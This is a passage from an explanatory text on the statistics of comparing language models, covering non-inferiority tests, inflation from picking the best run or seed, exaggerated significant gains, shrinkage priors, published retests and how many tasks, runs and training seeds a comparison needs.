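The interval for the change in functionality includes a loss of six points, which could cancel much of the benefit of an eight-point gain in security. Finding "no significant effect on functionality" therefore doesn't show that the model lost nothing from fine-tuning.

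Treating a non-significant loss as no loss also makes it easier to claim that function was preserved when the benchmark is small. Suppose the team had used only 20 tasks, and passes had fallen from 10 to 8, with two tasks gained and four lost. The score would have dropped by ten percentage points, but the sign test would give p = 0.69, so the drop would count as no loss.

In *non-inferiority testing*, a method widely used in drug trials, the team sets a *non-inferiority margin* before the evaluation, which is the largest loss it would accept. The test then assumes that the true loss is at least this large, rather than assuming no change as a standard test would. The data rule this out, and the team can claim non-inferiority, if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above minus the margin.

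With a margin of 3 points, the lower end of the interval has to be above −3. The team's is −6.3, so the claim fails. Some researchers instead use a 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a loss as large as the margin. Its lower end is −5.5, so the claim still fails.

The result depends heavily on the number of discordant tasks. The table keeps the benchmark at 164 tasks and the margin at 3 points.

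| Tasks gained and lost | Change | 95% interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 gained, 10 lost | −1.2 points | −6.3 to +3.8 | Not shown |
| 9 gained, 9 lost | 0 | −5.1 to +5.1 | Not shown |
| 11 gained, 7 lost | +2.4 points | −2.6 to +7.5 | Shown |
| 3 gained, 3 lost | 0 | −2.9 to +2.9 | Shown, narrowly |

When 18 task results differ between the baseline and the fine-tuned model, the team can show that any loss of function is within the margin only if the fine-tuned model scores higher. An unchanged score is not enough. Staying within the margin is much easier to show when the two models give the same result on nearly every task.

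A failed non-inferiority test does not show that the model got worse. If the whole interval were below −3, the data would show an unacceptable loss. The team's interval extends to both sides of −3, so whether any loss is acceptable remains open. An interval from −1.8 to −0.2 would show a loss that is real but acceptable, because it excludes zero and lies entirely within the margin.

No formula determines how large the margin should be, because it depends on how much functionality a user would give up for the security gain. A margin chosen after the results are known can make almost any loss acceptable. Losses within the margin can also add up over successive versions. If each of four versions may lose up to 3 points against the one before, the last could be 12 points worse than the original model. Comparing every version with the original avoids this.

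The functional tasks must also require the operations that a model might leave out to make its code safer. HumanEval's short functions rarely need to open files, query databases or run system commands, so a model that has learned to leave out such operations could keep its HumanEval score and still fail on the tasks where security matters. Dai and colleagues found large functional losses when they ran the functional tests on the same programs as the security checks. A team that claims its model lost no functionality therefore also needs functional results on its security tasks, after accounting for any faults in the tests.

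### Zero failures in *n* trials

Sometimes a changed model produces no insecure programs at all. If the true rate of insecure programs is *r*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent programs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The largest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of *n* tasks produces an insecure program, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. The limit is 6% for 50 tasks and 2.5% for 119 tasks, the size of CWEval. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/*n*, or 7.4% for 50 tasks, close to the 7.1% that the Wilson interval gives.

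The same limit applies to lost functionality. If a fine-tuned model still solves all 164 tasks that its baseline solved, the rate of losses on similar tasks is probably below 1.8%, or 2.2% with the two-sided limit. Both limits are within a margin of 3 points.

This limit holds only if the programs are independent, so a hundred programs for one task do not count as a hundred trials. Missed vulnerabilities also raise the limit. If a scanner detects a share *s* of insecure programs and reports none in *n* programs, the limit becomes about 3/(*s* × *n*). For 100 clean reports, the limit is about 3% if the scanner detects every insecure program, 5% if it detects 60% of them, and 31% if it detects only 2 in 21, as CodeQL did in the hand-checked sample.

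## How large is the true gain likely to be behind a reported one?

When a paper reports a gain of 3 points, the true gain is likely to be smaller. Laboratories tend to publish the results where chance favoured the new model. Averaging over many papers does not remove this bias, because it inflates most published gains.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a laboratory runs one model *k* times and reports the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best one exceeds the model's average by about *e_k* × *σ*, where

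*e_k* = ∫ *x* · *k* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*.

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a score drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*, and φ(*x*) is the height of that curve at *x*. The formula averages *x* over all the ways one run can score *x* while the other *k* − 1 score lower. The last column uses the standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs from the ten-run experiment on SWE-bench Verified.

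| Runs | *e_k* | Average excess of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points |

A laboratory that compares the best of ten runs of its new agent with a single run of an equally good baseline will therefore report a gain of 2.3 points on average. If it takes the best of ten for both agents, and both vary equally, the inflation cancels on average. Reported gains are inflated when developers give their own method more attempts than the baseline.

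The same arithmetic applies to anything a team chooses by its score, including the sampling seed. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that reasoning models' scores varied far more across 16 randomly chosen seeds than the researchers expected, especially on small benchmarks. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which is realistic for a small model on 30 mathematics problems, the best of 16 seeds is about 8.5 points above the average.

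Choosing a training seed can even reverse a ranking. *VAST* (2026) compares two training sets for agents that attack test systems, using three training seeds and 33 attempts per model. Models trained on the first set succeeded 0, 0 and 5 times, and models trained on the second succeeded 6, 6 and 2 times. The second set is ahead on average, by 4.7 successes to 1.7, but a team that ran only the third seed would have preferred the first. (All the successes were on one of the five targets, so the comparison says little about attacks in general.)

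The seed behind a first published result is not necessarily a lucky one. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* reports retraining its published models with two new seeds. The original models' pass@1 was within 0.15 points of the new models' average, while the gain was 4.2 to 5.0 points.

Checkpoints from one training run usually have similar scores, so choosing the best one inflates the reported score less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the average excess falls to *e_k* × *σ* × √(1 − *ρ*). With ten checkpoints, a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the best checkpoint exceeds the average by 1.6 points instead of 2.3.

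When a team tries ten strengths of a steering vector, their true scores may differ, so luck may explain only part of the winner's lead. If the true scores have a standard deviation of *τ* and the measurement errors have one of *σ*, the winner scores above the average strength by about *e_k* × √(*τ*² + *σ*²), and luck accounts for *σ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of that lead. When both standard deviations are 1.5 points, the best of ten leads by about 3.3 points, and half of that lead would disappear in a new test.

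Picking the benchmark with the largest gain inflates the gain further, because each gain includes the errors of two models. With one run per model, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.1 points, so if a change had no effect, its largest gain across ten benchmarks would average 3.3 points.

Selection could also explain much of the hypothetical team's result. By Wang's rule, the team's security comparison had a standard error of 4.9 points. Suppose the team had saved five versions of its model, none of them truly safer than the baseline, and the versions differed from each other as much as from the baseline. The version with the fewest insecure outputs would then appear about 4 points safer than the baseline on average, which is half of the reported 8 points.

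### When only significant gains count

Reporting only statistically significant gains also favors lucky runs. Suppose a change truly raises a model's score by 1 point, and the laboratory runs each model once, so the standard error is 2.1 points. The measured gain must be at least 4.2 points to reach p < 0.05, so every significant gain is at least four times the true one.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes this problem with three numbers. *Power* is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has a given size. The *exaggeration ratio* (Type M error, for magnitude) is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The *Type S error rate* (for sign) is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction.

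If the true gain is *D*, the standard error is *s*, and the errors follow a bell curve, then

power = Φ(*D*/*s* − 1.96) + Φ(−*D*/*s* − 1.96).

The first term is the chance of a significant gain and the second is the chance of a significant loss. For a true gain of 1 point and one run per model, these chances are 6.8% and 0.75%. Power is therefore under 8%, and about one in ten significant results shows a loss even though the change helped.

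| True gain | Runs of each model | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 8% | 5.1 | 10% |
| 2 points | 1 | 16% | 2.6 | 1% |
| 4 points | 1 | 47% | 1.4 | about 0.01% |
| 6 points | 1 | 81% | 1.1 | practically none |
| 1 point | 9 | 29% | 1.8 | 0.1% |

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%. Their main example is a study in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex ratio rarely exceed 1 or 2 percentage points, so they assumed a true difference of 1 point. Significant results from a study of that size would then overstate the difference eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign, neither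 of which can be seen from the small p-value.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language-model research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They compared claimed improvements on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, with the smallest true gain that each test would detect with 80% power.

| Test | Examples | Average claimed gain | Gain needed for 80% power |
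|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.7 points | 5.3 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |

The smallest test set, WNLI, is about the size of HumanEval. Most of the papers reported no significance test on these data. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about half would have been significant.

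They also looked for direct signs of selective publication in 117 comparisons where people rated the output of language systems. If researchers publish mainly the large effects, small studies should report larger gains than big ones. The data showed a slight trend in that direction, but it was well within chance (p = 0.32). The survey did not demonstrate selective publication, so the case that these gains are exaggerated rests on the studies' low statistical power.

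Low power also makes it less likely that a significant gain is real at all. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) gives the formula

probability that a significant effect is real = power × *R* / (power × *R* + 0.05),

where *R* is the odds, before the study, that the effect exists. If one change in five works, *R* is 1/4. A significant result then reflects a real effect 80% of the time when power is 80%, but only 29% of the time when power is 8%.

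### Updating on a reported gain

The formula above treats every change as either useful or useless. A more realistic assumption is that most changes have small effects, some good and some bad. A reader can describe this with a *prior*, the distribution of true gains they consider plausible before seeing the result, and combine it with the reported gain.

Suppose true gains are spread around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*, and a study reports a gain of *d* with standard error *s*. Bayes' rule then gives

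expected true gain = *d* × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²),

with a remaining standard deviation of *τs*/√(*τ*² + *s*²). The fraction is always below one, so the estimate moves towards zero. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, and it is stronger for noisier studies. The probability that the true gain is positive is Φ of the expected gain divided by the remaining standard deviation.

Suppose the reported gain is 3 points and the prior has a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run of each model, *s*² is 4.5, so the expected true gain is 3 × 1/5.5, or about 0.5 points, and the true gain has a 73% chance of being positive. With nine runs of each model, *s*² is 0.5, the expected true gain is 2.0 points, and the chance that the true gain is positive is over 99%.

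| Standard deviation of the prior | After one run each | After nine runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.2 points, 63% positive | 1.0 points, 99% positive |
| 1 point | 0.5 points, 73% positive | 2.0 points, over 99% positive |
| 2 points | 1.4 points, 83% positive | 2.7 points, over 99% positive |
| 4 points | 2.3 points, 89% positive | 2.9 points, over 99% positive |

These figures include only run-to-run variation, so they apply only to these two trained models on a fixed set of tasks. A claim about new tasks or new training seeds needs a larger *s*. If task sampling contributes a standard error of 1 point, combined with the run-to-run error by adding their squares, the expected gain after nine runs falls from 2.0 to 1.2 points, and the probability that the true gain is positive falls from over 99% to 94%.

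The formula also assumes that nobody picked the result from several. If the 3 points came from the best of ten runs against a single baseline run, subtracting the average inflation of 2.3 points leaves 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. With the 1-point prior, the expected true gain is then roughly 0.2 points, and there is a 58% chance that the true gain is positive.

For the hypothetical team's security result, a wider prior may be reasonable because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior considerably. If true reductions in insecure outputs have a standard deviation of 4 points, a reported reduction of 8 points with a standard error of 4.9 implies an expected true reduction of 3.2 points and an 85% probability of any improvement. These estimates don't account for scanner errors or a neutral training control.

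### Where the prior comes from

A laboratory can estimate the spread of true gains from its own records. The variance of measured gains is approximately *τ*² + *s*², so subtracting *s*² gives an estimate of *τ*². Suppose 40 past changes, each tested with one run per model, had measured gains with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Then the estimate of *τ*² is 6.25 − 4.5 = 1.75, and *τ* is about 1.3 points. This estimate is rough, because even with 40 changes the data are compatible with values of *τ* from zero to about 2.4 points.

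The records used to build the prior must include the changes that the laboratory abandoned, because a prior built from published successes is too optimistic. If the records include them, the reader needs no further correction for selective publication of large gains, because the formula already reduces a large measured gain to allow for luck. Card and colleagues used 57 published claims to predict the size of a typical improvement from the test and the baseline's score. Their method is convenient for outsiders, but any exaggeration in those claims carries over into its predictions. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* recommends pooling earlier studies with a correction for this bias.

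Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study. Using the study's own estimate is circular, because a result that is large by luck would make the study's statistical power look high. They also warn against using the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which may be larger than the true effect.

A real weakness of using a prior is that the reader's opinion can decide the answer. After one run of each model, the estimates in the table range from 0.2 to 2.3 points depending on the prior, though they disagree less after nine runs. A bell-curve prior can also be badly wrong about exceptional changes. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it would shrink a 25-point gain from single runs to 4.5 points. Yet *To See is Not to Master* reports a gain that large from fine-tuning for an unfamiliar library, and it recurred in every repetition. When a result is that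 far outside the prior, the reader should question the prior before dismissing the result.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration and wrong-sign calculations help neither to design a study nor to interpret one, and proposes testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. For a minimum of 1 point, a reported gain of 3 points gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 with one run of each model and 0.002 with nine. In this case, the test leads to much the same judgement as the 1-point prior, but the reader has to choose a minimum effect instead of the prior's spread.

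The two approaches differ more when a gain is barely significant. A reported gain of 4.5 points from single runs has p = 0.03 and an interval from 0.3 to 8.7 points. With the 1-point prior, the expected gain is only 0.8 points, and there is an 18% chance that the change made the model worse. Someone who distrusts priors would accept the gain as real, though of uncertain size.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use the method he proposed, because he does not want to summarise data by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after a study. The arithmetic still describes what happens when other people use significance as a filter.

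### Reasoning gains under one framework

The most detailed retest of published gains in language models is in mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues evaluated published reasoning models with the same software, hardware and answer checker, and tuned the sampling settings for each model. They used ten sampling seeds on three small tests taken from competitions (AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23) and three on larger tests.

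Other groups made several of the models by training R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model, further with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) introduced three of these, called Open-RS. The table compares the scores in that paper with the new averages and gives the standard deviation between seeds. The reported DeepScaleR score is the one Dang and Ngo quote for comparison.

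| Model | AIME'24, reported | AIME'24, measured | AMC'23, reported | AMC'23, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline) | – | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 80.0 | 73.0 ± 5.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 72.5 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | – | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

The highest Open-RS score on each competition fell in the retest, while two of the lower ones rose. This would happen if luck had helped put those scores at the top. The best result, Open-RS3 on AIME'24, had a reported lead of about 18 points over the baseline, but its lead in the retest was 1 point, with a standard error of 2.1.

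Luck alone probably does not explain Open-RS3's 17-point fall. The fall is 3.7 times the standard deviation between seeds, whereas the best of ten runs would typically be only 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Different settings may account for much of the rest. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature could move scores by up to 15 points, and that an Open-RS model's score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Dang and Ngo also chose checkpoints from steps 100, 50 and 50 of their three experiments. If they chose them by benchmark score, that would add to the inflation.

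Some gains persisted. DeepScaleR scored 8.3 points above the baseline on AIME'24, a lead of about 3.2 standard errors, and 8.0 points above it on AIME'25. Large gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also persisted. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model, beat its starting model by about 18 points on each competition.

AIME'25 was a useful check because its problems were newer. LIMR, another model trained with reinforcement learning, gained 10.0 points over its base model on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such differences as overfitting, in which developers adapt a method to one benchmark. LIMR still gained 12 points on MATH500, so its training had some benefit.

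Their verdicts are sometimes stricter than the spread between seeds justifies. They argue that most of the improvements fall within the range of the baseline's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single one. STILL-3, which they class as no significant improvement, led the baseline by 6.0 points on AIME'24, or 2.6 standard errors, but its lead on the other five tests was at most 1.7 points. With about ten models and six tests, a few results as large as the one on AIME'24 would be likely by chance.

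### Retests of code studies

The closest counterparts in code research repeat experiments with prompts and commercial models, so they do not measure how much papers exaggerate gains from training. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of FeedbackEval, a study of how models repair faulty Python programs, using the same tasks, faulty programs and feedback messages. The table shows how much better the models did when they saw the output of failed tests than when they received only a simple request to fix the program.

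| Gain from test feedback | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | +4.6 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4o, CoderEval | +2.4 points | +6.4 points |
| GPT-4o, average of both | +3.5 points | +2.9 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of both | +1.5 points | +4.1 points |

The larger of GPT-4o's two original gains disappeared and the smaller one grew, while their average hardly changed. Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 3 points for each benchmark, so chance could explain both changes. Claude's gain also grew, which is evidence against the original study having exaggerated gains in general. Both models' average scores across all feedback types changed by at most 1 point. A reader could therefore rely on the original finding that test feedback helps in Python, but not on the size of the gain on either benchmark.

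A broader attempt, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), examined 85 articles from two leading software engineering conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied research materials, but only five had code and data complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues ran those five repeatedly and checked whether the published values fell within a 95% interval of the new results. They could not fully reproduce any of them. Two seemed partly reproducible, and three did not seem reproducible. Commercial models can change between the original study and the retest, so these failures do not show that the original gains were due to luck.

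## How many tasks, runs and training seeds does a comparison need?

Before an evaluation starts, a team can calculate how large a gain it can detect. It needs to know how much scores vary and the smallest gain that would matter. The usual target is 80% power to detect that gain at p < 0.05.

### Runs per model

Suppose two models each run *n* times on the same tasks, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of *σ*. The difference between the models' average scores has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*), and a measured gain is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

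A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give only 50% power, because the measured gain falls below the true one half the time. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true gain *G* therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting *G* = 2.80 × *σ*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *G*²,

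or about 16*σ*²/*G*². Detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) applies this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations among its agents on SWE-bench Verified.

| True gain | Runs of each model, *σ* = 0.7 points | *σ* = 1.5 points | *σ* = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
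| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the median standard deviation, raising the power to 95% for a 2-point gain takes 15 runs instead of 9.

The formula assumes that the team knows *σ*, that *σ* is the same for both models, and that scores follow a bell curve. If the team has to estimate *σ* from the same runs, a t-test needs about one more run of each model. The bell curve seems reasonable here because 11 of the 12 sets of ten runs passed a normality test, although with ten runs the test would detect only a large departure.

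The required numbers are much higher for the agents that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested on predicting flight delays. They calculate that telling apart two agents on the same model would take 39 runs of each for a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, and 113 for a gap of 0.4. Detecting the change to a larger model would take 21, because that gap was 0.9 standard deviations. They chose the widest gaps between agents after seeing the results, so the true gaps are probably smaller and would take more runs to detect. For a new comparison, they recommend planning enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision.

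All these figures account only for run-to-run variation, not task-sampling error or training-seed variation. After 36 runs of each model, a team could detect a 1-point gain, but only for those two trained models on those 500 tasks.

### Tasks per benchmark

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks that includes the choice of tasks. If each of the two models makes *K* attempts per task, and *P* is the average variance of a single attempt at a task, the required number is

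*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* + 2*P*/*K*) / *G*².

Here *D* is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two models' success probabilities. The formula assumes that *P* is the same for both models. In his example, Miller assumes no variation between attempts and sets *D* to 1/9. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes 969 tasks, so he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

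For a fixed benchmark, the same formula gives the smallest detectable gain. With 198 tasks, the same *D* and *P* = 1/6, the smallest detectable gain is about 13 points with one attempt per task and 7.5 points with ten. With unlimited attempts, it would still be 6.6 points.

The hypothetical team's benchmarks are too small to support either of its claims. By Wang's rule, its security comparison on 100 tasks had a standard error of 4.9 points, so it had 80% power only for a true reduction of about 14 points or more. Detecting an 8-point reduction with the same power and one program per task would take about 300 tasks.

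Showing that fine-tuning preserved functionality would take even more tasks. Suppose fine-tuning has no average effect on functionality but changes the result on 11% of tasks, as it did on the team's benchmark. With one attempt per task, the team would need about 960 functional tasks, instead of the 164 it had, for an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below 3 points.

### The full budget for two training methods

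To compare two training methods, a team trains *S* models with each, runs each model *K* times, and uses the same *N* tasks throughout. The variance of the measured gain is then

2*T*/*S* + 2*P*/(*NSK*) + *D*/*N*.

- *T* is the training-seed variance, the variance of the true benchmark score between models trained by the same method.
- *P* is the per-task attempt variance, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks.
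- *D* is the per-task difference variance. It measures how much the true difference between the methods, averaged over seeds, varies from task to task.

Each method's average includes *S* seeds and *NSK* attempts. The factor of 2 is there because both averages have error from seeds and attempts. The task part, *D*/*N*, depends only on the number of tasks, since every model is tested on the same ones.

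Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, with *T* = 2.25, *P*/*N* = 2.0 and *D*/*N* = 0.4, all in squared percentage points. The standard deviation is then 1.5 points for true scores across seeds and 1.4 points for single runs of one model. The last column is 2.80 times the standard error.

| Seeds per method | Runs per seed | Seed part | Attempt part | Task part | Standard error | Gain detectable with 80% power |
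|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |

Five seeds with two runs each give a much smaller standard error than one seed with ten runs, although both use ten runs in total. With one seed per method, adding runs or tasks cannot reduce the standard error below √4.5 = 2.1 points. The last column is calculated as if the team knew the variances in advance. If the team instead estimates the spread from five seeds per method, the detectable gain is closer to 4.2 points.

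Training usually costs more than evaluation, so the cheapest plan is rarely one run per seed. If training a model costs as much as *C* benchmark runs, the most precise result for the money comes from about

*K* = √(*C* × (*P*/*N*) / *T*)

runs per seed. For the values above, that is about four runs when training costs as much as 20 runs, and about nine when it costs as much as 100.

The same limit applies outside training, because averaging repetitions does not reduce an error they all share. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured this shared error on 120 tasks for an evolutionary search that consults a language model. Each repetition within a run had a standard error of about 0.9 solved tasks, and all repetitions in the same run shared a further error of 1.63. Averaging three repetitions therefore gave a standard error of 1.71, and more repetitions could not have brought it below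 1.63.

### What the budget assumes

The formula assumes that seeds, tasks and attempts are independent draws, and that *T* and *P* are the same for both methods. Tasks from the same software project are not independent, which increases the task part.

It also assumes no interaction between seed and task. One seed may produce a model that is unusually good at database tasks, while another does better on text processing. If these effects have a variance of *I* per task, they add 2*I*/(*NS*) to the variance of the gain. A team that estimates *T* from scores on the same benchmark should not add this term, because its estimate already includes *I*/*N*. But that estimate would be too high for a larger benchmark, where more of the interaction averages out.

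The observed variance between trained models also includes run-to-run variation. If models trained from different seeds, with one run each, have a variance of 4.25 squared points, and *P*/*N* is 2.0, the estimate of *T* is 4.25 − 2.0 = 2.25. Using 4.25 for *T* would count the attempt variance twice.

If the baseline is a fixed model that nobody retrains, the seed part is *T*/*S* instead of 2*T*/*S*, but the team still has to run the baseline several times.

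### Planning from a pilot

The values of *T*, *P* and *D* have to come from earlier experiments, and *T* is the hardest to estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points between three training seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Ignoring the other sources of error, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods would take 13 seeds per method if the true value were 4.4, 4 if it were 2.3, and about 480 if it were 27.7. A three-seed pilot can therefore reveal that the spread is a problem, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how many seeds are needed.

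*What Broke & Why* calculates that when scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, each method needs about 16 seeds to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Most comparisons of training methods use far fewer seeds.

A pilot also has to repeat everything that would change if someone else used the method. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) studied an agent that operates websites. For each of three kinds of correction, they trained it on three independently collected batches of data, with eight training seeds per batch. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance for each kind of correction. On the hardest one, the choice of batch explained 48%, and much of the rest came from differences between training runs that should have been identical.

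Taking subsets of a single batch instead of collecting new batches reduced the standard deviation on the hardest correction from 36 points to 18. None of the 24 models failed almost completely, whereas three of ten had done so with fresh data. These results come from one agent, and the task was not programming. But if a method for secure code generates its own training examples, *S* should count complete repetitions with new examples, because changing only the seed could make the method look much more stable than it is.

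The results for the hardest correction also violate the bell-curve assumption, because the models tended to learn it either well or hardly at all. A planning formula based on one standard deviation is then only a rough guide, and the share of failed training runs is worth reporting separately.

### When training is too costly to repeat

Adding tasks reduces the attempt and task parts of the variance but leaves the seed part unchanged. In the worked example, doubling the benchmark to 1,000 tasks with one seed and one run reduces the standard error from 3.0 to 2.6 points. Adding tasks helps most when the seed variance is small or the claim is only about the specific models that were trained.

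Paired analysis only requires the team to keep the result of each task. Suppose the models in the example solve about half the tasks. Without pairing, differences in difficulty would contribute 6.0 squared points to the variance instead of 0.4, and the standard error for five seeds with two runs each would rise from 1.3 to 2.7 points. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error more here than doubling the number of seeds would.

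A team can average over checkpoints it has already saved, as Wang did. If checkpoints behave like extra runs, averaging five of them reduces the attempt part in the worked example from 4.0 to 0.8. The seed part stays at 4.5 because the checkpoints share a seed. *What Broke & Why* rules out using the spread between checkpoints to calculate how many seeds a claim needs.

Wang also raises a caution about averages that applies to code. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Pass@1 is 10% for A and 50% for B. But if reliable tests can pick out a correct program, A will solve every task given enough attempts, while B will still solve only half. Averaging over more results makes pass@1 more precise, but does not make it the right measure for a system that can try many times.

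A team can also repeat the comparison with several seeds on a smaller model, then train the full-sized model once. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), a study of how to divide a data budget between two stages of training, did not repeat all its experiments because each new seed would have multiplied the compute required. It ran three seeds on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found the same general pattern each time. Repeated small-scale results are good evidence that a method can work, but a larger model may gain less or vary more.

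Some teams can reduce the variance between seeds. *What Broke & Why* reports that training with weights stored in a 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of ordinary 16-bit training. This reduced the required number of seeds from 56 to about 7, because that number depends on the square of the standard deviation. However, a team that measures a gain in 4-bit training but plans to train in 16 bits would have to assume that the gain carries over.

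The remaining option is to make a narrower claim. With the variances above, one seed per method and ten runs of each model, the smallest gain the team can detect depends on which claim it wants to make.

| Claim | Parts of the variance included | Standard error | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model is better on these 500 tasks | Attempts | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| This model is better on tasks of this kind | Attempts and tasks | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
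| This training method produces better models | Attempts, tasks and seeds | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |

A measured gain of 4 points would be strong evidence for the two claims about the model but weak evidence for the claim about the method. A lab that trained once could report the first two claims and leave the third to later work.

The published intervals in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cover only the choice of problems, so the paper adds the variance between two control seeds and makes no claim that depends on a difference below about 3 points. This is better than ignoring seeds, but two seeds give a very poor estimate of the variation between seeds, and the true threshold could be much higher.

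### When to stop adding seeds

A team may train three models with a new method, find p = 0.09, and decide to train a fourth. If it keeps adding seeds until p falls below 0.05, the p-value no longer has its usual meaning, because each test is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance, and the team stops only when it gets one.

The table shows the effect for a method that makes no difference, assuming the team tests at equally spaced points and knows the spread of scores.

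| Number of tests | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 | Threshold at every test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

Researchers who keep adding seeds until a result is significant are certain to get one eventually if there is no limit on the number of seeds. The gain they measure when they stop also overstates the true gain on average, as does any gain selected for being significant.

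The same problem arises when a team runs more attempts with a model it has already trained. Sahu and Pandey began with five attempts per model on each of three website tasks. Their fine-tuned agent seemed to help on one task, so they added attempts on that task "to tighten the interval and reach significance". The agent ended with 8 successes in 20 attempts, against 0 in 15 for the original model (p = 0.006). That p-value is too low because it ignores the decision to continue. A simple and cautious correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests. The result is still fairly strong, since the corrected value would stay below 0.05 for up to eight tests. This correction is possible because Sahu and Pandey disclosed their decision to add attempts.

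The simplest safe rule is to fix the number of seeds in advance and report every model trained. *DISCOVER* (2026), which compares a method of selecting training data with random selection, fixed its seeds beforehand and reported every run it launched. With 10% of the data, its method beat random selection by an average of 3.25 points over three seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.4. With 5% of the data, random selection won the main run but trailed by an average of 3 points over three seeds.

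A team that wants to be able to stop early can fix the number of tests beforehand and use the stricter threshold in the table. With five tests, it would stop early only if p is below 0.016. If it has only a few seeds, it also has to use a test that accounts for uncertainty in the estimated spread.

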